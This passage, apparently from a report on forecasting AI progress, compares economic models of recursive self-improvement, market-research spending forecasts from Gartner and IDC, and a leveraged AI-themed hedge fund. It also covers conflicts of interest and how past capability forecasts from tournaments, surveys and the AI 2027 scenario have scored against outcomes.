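Two economics papers from autumn 2026 try to settle that question with data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration as a product:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithms and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI's data suggest that a tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 15 points to the index, or 6.5 points for each unit increase in its natural logarithm. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

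To see how close this is, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. If AI gave researchers no help at first and now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, productivity rose by 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cotra's tenfold uplift works out to about 8% per point when spread over the roughly 29 points that Anthropic's models gained in a year on the company's version of the index. Both figures overstate the gain in research effort because they measure only labor. If experiment compute counts for half of research effort, the gain is only about 4% per point.

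The threshold is just as uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold, which would put the return to research at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. An average over a year or more can also miss a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing. The calculation is therefore a reason to doubt that progress was already sustaining itself in 2026, but it doesn't rule that out for 2027.

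They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, the gain in research effort from a more capable model. They found no data on how much AI companies spend on inference for research, though OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies could learn how far labor substitutes for compute by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each. More cheaply, they could ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

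*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides the feedback into two parts. As AI becomes more capable, it can do a larger share of research tasks, and as it becomes more efficient, the same chips can do more work on the tasks it has already taken over. An explosion needs both, because with efficiency gains alone, research is still limited by the tasks that only humans can do, while with capability gains alone, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

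Tadepalli estimates a return to research for each part, and both returns must exceed 1. The return for capability is 3.45. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while the number of researchers grew about 2.4-fold. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model is more useful for showing that the result depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The published estimates behind this input range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold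 a year.

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, which may make an explosion look too likely. It also leaves out AI with better research taste than any human, which could make one look too unlikely. The AI Futures Model includes both, but more of its parameters are guesses.

### Judgment after the model has run

The people who build these models adjust the output using their own judgment. In December 2025 Eli Lifland's version of the AI Futures Model gave a median in late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages that it doesn't represent. Lifland had similarly moved an earlier model's date from December 2028 to 2030, and thought in hindsight that the later date looked better. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, mostly deferred to the model but gave some weight to a feeling that full automation of coding was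 less than five years away.

Forecasters also use judgment to change the inputs between runs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, partly because new data pointed to a faster doubling of the time horizon. But Kokotajlo also cut the horizon needed to replace programmers from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. With a doubling time of four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

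By November the adjustments had to make up for the model's failure to anticipate METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but couldn't reach a strong conclusion. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they name METR's report as the biggest single influence.

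## How market research differs

Market researchers mostly forecast how much customers will spend on AI, what they will buy, and which suppliers they will buy from. Firms such as Gartner and IDC start from suppliers' past sales, add surveys of buyers and what companies tell investors about their plans, then project each category of spending forward. Consultancies do similar work for clients who are deciding what to buy. Bank analysts usually forecast one company at a time, because their clients trade its shares.

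Gartner (2026) bases its widest forecast, which covers all information technology, mainly on the sales of more than a thousand vendors. In July, the company expected spending on data center systems to reach $822 billion in 2026, up 62.5% from 2025. Forecasting AI spending is harder because forecasters have to decide which products count as AI.

### What counts as AI spending

In September 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that the world would spend $2.02 trillion on AI in 2026. More than a quarter of that, $538 billion, was for smartphones and PCs with AI features, many of which people would probably have bought anyway. Generative AI models accounted for $26 billion, or about 1%. Gartner listed AI servers ($330 billion) and AI chips ($268 billion) separately, and didn't say whether it had counted the chips inside servers twice.

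IDC counts only servers and storage as AI infrastructure, while Gartner also includes networks, cloud services, chips and devices. IDC (2026) put spending in 2025 at $318 billion, compared with Gartner's figure of about $970 billion. Their forecasts of server spending in 2026 are fairly close. In April, IDC forecast $487 billion, including a little storage, and in November, Gartner forecast $528 billion.

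### How the forecasts changed

Gartner raised its forecast for 2026 four times in 14 months:

| Published | Total for 2026 | AI servers in 2026 | Total for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $2.02 trillion | $330 billion | Not given |
| January 2026 | $2.53 trillion | About $430 billion | $3.34 trillion |
| May 2026 | $2.60 trillion | Not given | $3.49 trillion |
| September 2026 | $2.7 trillion | Not given | Not given |
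| November 2026 | $2.75 trillion | $528 billion | $4.05 trillion |

About three-quarters of the first increase came from a higher starting point, and the rest came from faster growth. In January Gartner (2026) redrew its categories and raised its figure for 2025 from $1.48 trillion to $1.76 trillion. If it had applied September's growth rate to the new 2025 figure, the forecast for 2026 would have been $2.40 trillion. The forecast for servers, which rose by 60%, is a better guide to how far Gartner changed its mind, because that category kept its name.

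IDC made similar revisions to its forecast of AI infrastructure spending in 2029. The forecast was $758 billion in October 2025 (ICTbusiness, *AI Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758 Billion by 2029*), more than $902 billion in February 2026 (Fernandez, 2026), and over $1 trillion by April. IDC (2025) said it made the October revision because it no longer expected American demand for AI servers to slow in late 2025 and early 2026. In February it still expected growth to fall to around 25% a year late in the decade.

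### The two kinds of forecast compared

| | Market research | Forecasting from inputs |
|---|---|---|
| What is forecast | Spending and revenue | AI capability, and the inputs that produce it |
| Unit | Dollars | FLOP, H100-equivalents, index points, time horizons |
| Causal model | Customers' budgets, suppliers' capacity, prices | Compute, algorithms and research labor |
| Time span | Usually one to five years | Up to a milestone, which may be one year away or twenty |
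| Uncertainty | Usually one number | Usually a range or a set of simulations |
| Openness | Free summaries, with details for clients | Mostly public data and equations, often with code |
| Who pays | Clients, including technology vendors | Mostly donors and grantmakers, sometimes AI companies |

Gartner's model of customers is partly a theory of how they feel about new technology. In January it placed AI in the "Trough of Disillusionment" for all of 2026, meaning the stage at which buyers lose patience with a technology. After that, its forecasts of what businesses would buy hardly changed. According to the November table in IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, expected 2026 spending had fallen from $589 billion to $576 billion for AI services and risen by about 1% for software. Infrastructure accounted for $197 billion of the $218 billion increase in the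 total forecast. The theory may describe ordinary corporate buyers well, but it doesn't explain why cloud companies kept building infrastructure.

In May, Gartner (2026) put the 2026 total at $2,595,667 million, without a range. Six months later its estimate was $150 billion higher. Clients can't tell from a single figure whether Gartner considered such a revision likely. Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals and the code behind many of its chip estimates, so readers can see which assumption would have to be wrong for an estimate to be off.

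### What a year of server spending implies

A market researcher would want to know whether buyers of AI servers will earn their money back. Gartner expects them to spend $528 billion on servers in 2026. If they write the servers off over five years, the purchases add about $106 billion a year to their costs, before electricity and buildings. In July Gartner (2026) expected customers to spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026, including $28 billion on generative models. Most of the return would therefore have to come from finished software, from better advertising and other uses inside the buyers' own businesses, or from much higher sales later. Gartner nevertheless expects server spending to grow by 81% in 2027, to $957 billion.

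Someone forecasting capability would turn the same $528 billion into chips:

1. SemiAnalysis estimates that a server with 72 Blackwell chips costs between $44,000 and $49,000 per chip. At those prices, the money buys 10.8 to 12 million chips, or about 27 to 30 million H100-equivalents. That is close to the 33 million that would be sold in 2026 if compute sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year.
2. If the chips run for a year at 40% utilization, they perform about 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP.
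3. OpenAI used about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer with the same share of the new chips would get 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP.
4. If half goes to research and development, and a tenth of that to final training runs, the runs total 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. This is about three times the largest known run, Grok 4's.
5. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a threefold increase adds 7 or 8, if the developer puts it all into one model.

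The market researcher is left with a doubt about revenue, while the forecaster predicts a modest gain in capability, not counting any progress in algorithms. The fourth step is the least certain. The result would double if a developer used a fifth of its research compute on final runs, as MiniMax did. The calculation also assumes that every server holds Nvidia chips, and ignores the months needed to install them.

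### Prices, demand and financing

The price in the first step came from a commercial research firm. The bank HSBC estimated that the same server cost $2.6 million, or about $36,000 per chip, which would raise the result to 37 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI draws on both estimates for its chip counts, so any errors in them carry over into forecasts based on those counts.

Market researchers are also quicker to notice when prices move. Gartner attributes part of the growth in server spending to "memflation", the rising price of memory chips. Kitson (2026), in *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*, quotes the firm as saying that higher memory prices have hardly affected demand. When prices rise but demand holds, spending can grow without a matching rise in compute. If spending grows by the forecast 81% in 2027 and chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar, as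 they historically have, the compute sold will grow 2.4-fold. If buyers instead pay 15% more for the same computation, it will grow only 1.6-fold. In that case, a forecaster who relied on the historical trend would overestimate the compute sold by about 50%.

Satellite images and chip counts also can't show demand. Gartner says technology companies and hyperscalers have driven AI spending so far, and other businesses have yet to spend heavily. IDC (2025) expects service providers to account for 80% of infrastructure spending through 2029. If most of the money comes from a few companies, growth in compute depends on their profits and on how much they can borrow. In October Gartner warned that over $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be exposed to impairment by 2030, meaning that owners might have to write down the value of their equipment. A forecaster who extends the trend in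 chip sales assumes that someone will keep paying for the chips, and market research provides better evidence on that than any measurement of the inputs.

### SemiAnalysis as a business

SemiAnalysis uses the same kinds of evidence as input-based forecasters but sells the results as market research. According to the Federation of American Scientists, companies buy its data-center model for forecasting, business intelligence, and tracking energy use and construction. Because these customers have money at stake and sometimes know the true figures for their own sites, SemiAnalysis has a strong reason to be accurate, though less reason to publish its mistakes.

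Some of SemiAnalysis's price estimates are public. In May 2023 the firm estimated that the H100s inside a server cost about $24,000 each, and Epoch AI couldn't find another report of such a low price at the time. In 2024 SemiAnalysis gave the same average price for the H100 and the H200, though the H200 costs more to make. Epoch AI suspects that SemiAnalysis rounded the figures. Neither case shows a serious error. Epoch AI also relies on SemiAnalysis for its Huawei estimate, so agreement between the two is often not independent confirmation.

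### A hedge fund with a view on AI progress

*How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) describes how Leopold Aschenbrenner followed his essay series *Situational Awareness* with a hedge fund of the same name. Situational Awareness LP trades shares based on a view of where AI is heading, so its results look like a test of that view.

The public evidence comes from Form 13F, on which large American investment managers list certain holdings every quarter. Situational Awareness LP filed its first, *Form 13F-HR* (2025), for the end of 2024. Arkolith, which compiles such filings, puts the reported value at $255 million on that date, $5.5 billion a year later and $13.7 billion in March 2026. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026) gives $20.2 billion for June and $1.6 billion for September.

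These totals are easy to misread. The form leaves out cash, private companies and short positions, which profit when a share falls. It counts an option at the full value of the shares it covers, however little the option cost. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Q1 2026 13F* reports that the March filing included put options, which also gain value when a share falls, covering about $8.5 billion of AI chip stocks. Someone who knew only that the fund expected rapid AI progress would probably not have predicted those holdings.

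By the end of June the fund had more than $11 billion in the memory-chip makers Micron and SanDisk. Over the next 29 days Micron fell 36% and SanDisk 55%, while the S&P 500 fell 2% (Richmond, 2026, *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet That Unraveled*). The fund had reportedly borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of its own (Roytburg, 2026, *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*). Even at the lower figure, a 25% fall in the portfolio would wipe out the investors' money. Lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund sold most of its public shares to the investment firm Citadel at more than 10% below market value.

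Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund was still up 88.5% for the year through September. It must therefore have grown more than fivefold in the first half. An observer who judged Aschenbrenner's forecasts by the fund's returns would have called them brilliant in June and poor in July, although a month of share prices is almost no evidence about when AI will be able to do research. Even Micron's business was thriving, with quarterly revenue up 379% on the year before, according to Beren.

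Returns would be weak evidence even without the borrowing. Share prices already reflect what other investors expect, so a fund profits only if it disagrees with them, is right, and picks the companies that benefit. Memory makers can do well because memory is scarce, whether AI replaces researchers in 2027 or in 2040. The fund has also made only a few large bets, and they tend to rise and fall together, so the sample is too small to separate skill from luck.

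The September filing is just as hard to interpret. The largest holding it lists is $441 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI chips. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* notes that SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October, but the filing doesn't show whether the fund still owned them. In August the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, subpoenaed banks for information about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, point out that such an inquiry doesn't mean the fund is a target.

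### Conflicts of interest

Aschenbrenner's case shows how closely forecasting, investing and AI companies can overlap. The fund's stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $5 billion shortly before the company went public, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. Roytburg reported in July that Aschenbrenner was about to marry the chief of staff to Anthropic's CEO. The fund also earns a share of its assets and profits, as FINTRX's *Situational Awareness LP* records. Forecasts of rapid progress could attract investors and raise the value of its holdings. Aschenbrenner may believe these forecasts entirely, but readers should know about the financial interests involved.

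Commercial analysts also have conflicts of interest. Gartner sells advice to executives who buy technology and to the vendors who sell it, and vendors like to show investors that their market is large. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, whose analysts cover AI stocks, were among the lenders to Aschenbrenner's fund. A bank can profit from enthusiasm about AI through its loans and trading even if its analysts work separately.

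Nonprofit forecasters don't sell forecasts, but some depend on AI companies for money, as Epoch AI did for its capability index, or for access, as METR does. Many people also entered this field because they worry about AI risk. A researcher on a fellowship from GovAI, a research group on AI governance, wrote the Federation of American Scientists' satellite study, and had also been a fellow of an alignment research program. Such a background hardly affects a count of cooling fans, but it could matter more when a forecaster has to guess how long a time horizon AI needs before it can replace programmers, because a shorter horizon gives an earlier date and makes a warning more urgent.

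Technology vendors, investors in AI and people who want governments to act soon can all benefit from high forecasts, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. But these incentives didn't make the early spending forecasts too high. Gartner and IDC both had clients who would have welcomed larger numbers in 2025, but both had to raise their forecasts repeatedly.

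## How the forecasts have turned out

Forecasters usually score a probability with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions about world events, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. That forecast scores (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95. AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance, which scores 0.84.

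Forecasts of a quantity, such as a benchmark score, often come with a range. If a forecaster's 80% ranges are the right width, about four in five should contain the true value.

Forecasts of inputs, test results and the arrival of transformative AI need separate scores. (Transformative AI here means AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year.) An analyst can predict spending correctly and still misjudge what it will achieve. Nobody can yet score a forecast that transformative AI will arrive around 2040, however accurate the forecaster's predictions of last year's benchmark results were.

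### Spending and algorithms

Some of the most detailed early forecasts of inputs come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other risks. The researcher Rose Hadshar and the institute compared their forecasts with the default settings of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model from May 2023, which extend historical trends. The last column adds later evidence:

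| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2023 | About $700 million in 2025 |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% | More than 200% |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.2–1.6× | 1.4–1.7× | 1.6–4.5× | Disputed, but most central estimates are 3× or more |

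The $700 million is a rough estimate of the cost of training Grok 4. Its 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 350 million chip-hours at 40% utilization, and I assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour. I calculated the growth rate from that estimate and Epoch AI's figure of $60 million for 2023. As a check, if the computation used in training runs grows fivefold a year and chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar each year, the cost should rise almost fourfold a year.

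Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, calculated that the superforecasters' median forecasts had spending double every 8.4 years from 2024 to 2050. Starting from $35 million, that gives about $300 million in 2050. Grok 4 probably cost more than twice that in 2025. The forecast growth rates are averages up to 2050, so one fast year alone wouldn't prove them wrong, but this gap is too large for that to matter.

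Epoch AI's forecast was much closer but also too low. At 91% a year, the top of its range, the cost would have grown from $60 million in 2023 to only $220 million in 2025. Cotra's 2020 forecast of a $1 billion run in 2025 came closest, although in 2022 she decided that a run of that size was less likely.

Many of the tournament's forecasters started from the cost of existing models and applied a modest multiplier. One team wrote that training cost "seems to have been stuck in the $10M figure". Others pointed to cutbacks at Meta and Google, or to a shortage of text for training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters, because they finished a month before ChatGPT came out, while Epoch AI had another half-year of research to draw on.

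The forecast of algorithmic progress is harder to score because the tournament asked how much more efficiently developers would be able to train an image classifier, and most later research covers language models. Efficiency at image classification had improved 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7 times a year. Some teams extended that rate. Others thought it was too fast to last, or noticed that nobody was submitting new results to the public leaderboard. The superforecasters' range is below most estimates for language models, but it includes the 1.57 times a year that Patel and Han found in experiments with public data and methods.

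Errors in these inputs can move a predicted date by decades. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into the Direct Approach model, its median date for transformative AI moved from 2036 to 2065, mostly because they expected spending to grow more slowly. With the experts' figures it was 2052. But the superforecasters also disagreed with the model itself. With their inputs it gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while they gave 3.75%. They could therefore admit they were wrong about spending and still expect transformative AI to be far off.

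### Test scores and milestones

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports on the first 38 questions with known outcomes. Four were about what AI models could do: the Olympiad question, and the best scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). On average, experts had given these four outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

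An earlier contest had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and they had considered the score reached on the MATH benchmark very unlikely.

Forecasts for 2025 went better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people who had answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends:

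| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
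| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts missed most clearly on revenue, where only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the true value, compared with 70–87% for the benchmarks. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, since the three companies were already earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But even if respondents had tripled the correct figure, they would have forecast only about $19 billion.

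The FrontierMath forecasts look more impressive than they were, because the people who answered late had already seen much of the year's progress. Before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the best score was 2%, and the median forecast was well below the eventual result. After o3 scored about 24%, the median forecast was slightly too high.

### Todd's scoring and the expert panel

Forecasters did worse in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, superforecasters and members of the public. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own answers as a panelist:

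| Question | What others expected | What Todd expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mostly less than Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Experts: 14% by the end of 2026 | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
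| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $225 billion for leading developers by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: around 2054 | 7% chance by December 2027 | Apparently September 2026 |

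Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen. Todd calls this a small error, but an error of up to threefold would matter a great deal in a forecast several years ahead.

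The mathematics forecasts were the furthest off. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers produced the median of 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, by 2040. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

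Todd gives two other reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that at low scores, a rise from 10% to 20% is about as large a step as one from 2% to 4%. Forecasts that assume equal gains in percentage points will be far too low once scores start to climb. The AI Digest's respondents avoided this mistake on FrontierMath. They expected 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd, answering that August, expected only 32% a year later.

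Some of the panel's forecasts were out of date almost immediately. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, before the survey had closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3.1 hours.

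The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro failed even sooner. The median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 had reached it by the time the results came out, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The miss is less dramatic than it sounds because the test set had only 15 problems, according to a comment under the institute's post. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five, and each extra solution adds almost seven points.

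### Reviews of AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a pace of progress for each of its numerical predictions. If the scenario predicted that a score would rise 40 points in a year and it rose 30, the pace is 75%. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and later revised it to 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised it to between 70% and 90%, but the project had by then dropped some of the older predictions, so the grades aren't fully comparable.

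The grade also depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging categories of predictions gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an independent review, found that reality was a month behind the scenario in September 2025. Because the scenario was less than six months old, that delay meant a pace of a little over 80%, which is closer to 65% than a one-month delay might suggest.

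The average hides large differences between predictions. Second Thoughts, a blog that reviewed the scenario, noted that by the authors' own February estimate, AI's boost to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. Benchmark scores and data-center construction had raised the average. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, by METR's estimate, the AI-driven speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The prediction that had looked worst in February therefore looked too cautious by November, but this reversal reflects how poorly anyone can measure the speed-up as much as it reflects the scenario's accuracy.

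*AI 2027* made its largest numerical error in predicting how important the public would consider AI. It also made predictions without numbers. The authors concede that China has not merged its AI projects into a national effort, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026. They also doubt that leading American companies have reached the level of security it described.

When the scenario came out, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median date had already moved to 2028 and that other members of the team expected later dates. It suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast outcome. If so, the team should have expected progress to run somewhat behind the scenario, and 70–90% of the scenario's pace fits their forecasts better than 100% would have.

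In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares *AI 2027* with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's work, and judges the scenario much more harshly. At 80% reliability, its time horizons were more than 100 times as long as those Naam derives from the companies' data. Extrapolations of METR's measure were 33 to 41 times too long. Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so the two kinds of horizon measure different things. But the scenario's readers care about real research, and its forecast of progress there was far too fast.

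We can check only part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* so far. Training runs have grown faster than the roughly 3.2-fold a year it assumed, and Ho's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress is also higher than the essay's. We don't yet know whether its forecast of an AI researcher by 2027 will prove correct.

### The modelers' own miss

The forecasters who follow the inputs most closely also underestimated the pace of progress in 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, the AI Futures Project's August model gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold acceleration that the project accepted in November. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team was also surprised.

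Lifland and colleagues have no firm explanation for the miss, but the project's earlier revisions may help explain it. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its forecast for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

Kokotajlo also discounted what Anthropic's staff reported. They had put their gain from AI at about fourfold in April 2026, but in August he set the speed-up in coding at twofold. The surveys suggested that the gain above 1 was doubling every three and a half months, and he chose five, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgment. His settings imply a gain of about 2.5 times by November:

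1 + (2 − 1) × 2^(3/5) ≈ 2.5

If he had taken the surveys at face value, he would have predicted a gain of about 11 times by October:

1 + (4 − 1) × 2^(6/3.5) ≈ 11

Anthropic's staff then reported 12. This fits the trend in earlier self-reports but doesn't show that they were accurate. Discounting them was reasonable, because developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But that discounting would also explain why several well-informed people missed in the same direction. They also relied on one another, since Kokotajlo had used a private estimate from Greenblatt to set the twofold figure.

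In August Kokotajlo felt somewhat more confident because three ways of estimating the date gave nearly the same answer. Three months later, the new evidence was unexpected under all three. The update also acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views.

Greenblatt had already lowered his odds of early automation in 2025, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. He thought that automating AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. Mowshowitz argues that the warning signs were public by the autumn of 2026, since six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

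The modelers may also have been right the first time. METR considered a 1.3x total acceleration plausible. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be 1.24x, which is within Greenblatt's range. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people have changed their forecasts too quickly. He thinks more experiment compute probably explains some of the acceleration. He adds that faster AI research is not evidence that AI will soon outperform experts in other fields, where data may be hard to collect.

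### Whether better-informed forecasters do better

So far the better-informed groups have usually come closer. Epoch AI beat the superforecasters on spending, and experts beat them on the tournament's AI questions. But this evidence is limited, because there were few questions and they weren't independent. Someone who underestimates how fast language models will improve will be too low on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad all at once, so the four misses are closer to one mistake than to four. Getting more evidence takes years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that by June 2023, only 69 of the 111 questions in a series Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019 had clear answers.

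AI also progressed quickly throughout the period, so anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have scored well, even without good reasons. The tournament's climate questions help test whether this explains the experts' results on AI. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air, experts by more. The experts seem to have been more optimistic about technology in general, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

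The AI Digest survey's respondents all followed AI fairly closely, so their answers can also be used to test whether people who expect faster progress make more accurate forecasts. Those who expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions for 2025 than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance.

In the tournament, neither individual forecasters nor their combined median did better than a program that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, which favored such simple rules. Still, several of the largest misses came from people who knew the trend and departed from it, as the forecasters of training cost did. Specialists may be useful mainly because they know which trend to extend. Testing whether they add anything more would require scoring their models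 against the trend lines that the models start from.

Forecasters also did most of the scoring. Todd and the AI Futures Project graded their own work (Todd's forecasts and the Project's scenario), and the Project helped write Epoch AI's analysis of the survey. They were open about their errors, but they chose which questions to count.

### Generalists and specialists

Critics of generalist forecasters argue that long-range questions about AI suit them badly. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about world events, which most educated people have followed all their lives. Those questions resolved within months, so forecasters got frequent feedback, and they had many past cases to compare. Few of them had a similar background in AI in 2022, and forecasters who habitually expect unusual growth to return to normal will guess too low when it continues. *AIA Forecaster* (2025),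 a report on an automated forecasting system, notes that skill in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another, but also that specialists are often poor forecasters in their own fields.

Defenders of the generalists reply that specialists aren't a neutral sample. People who think AI will soon transform the world are more likely to study it than people who think it overrated, so agreement among specialists partly reflects who joins the group. The AI Digest recruited its respondents mostly through its newsletter and social media, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that highly capable AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They also expected the public to be about three times as worried about technology as it was.

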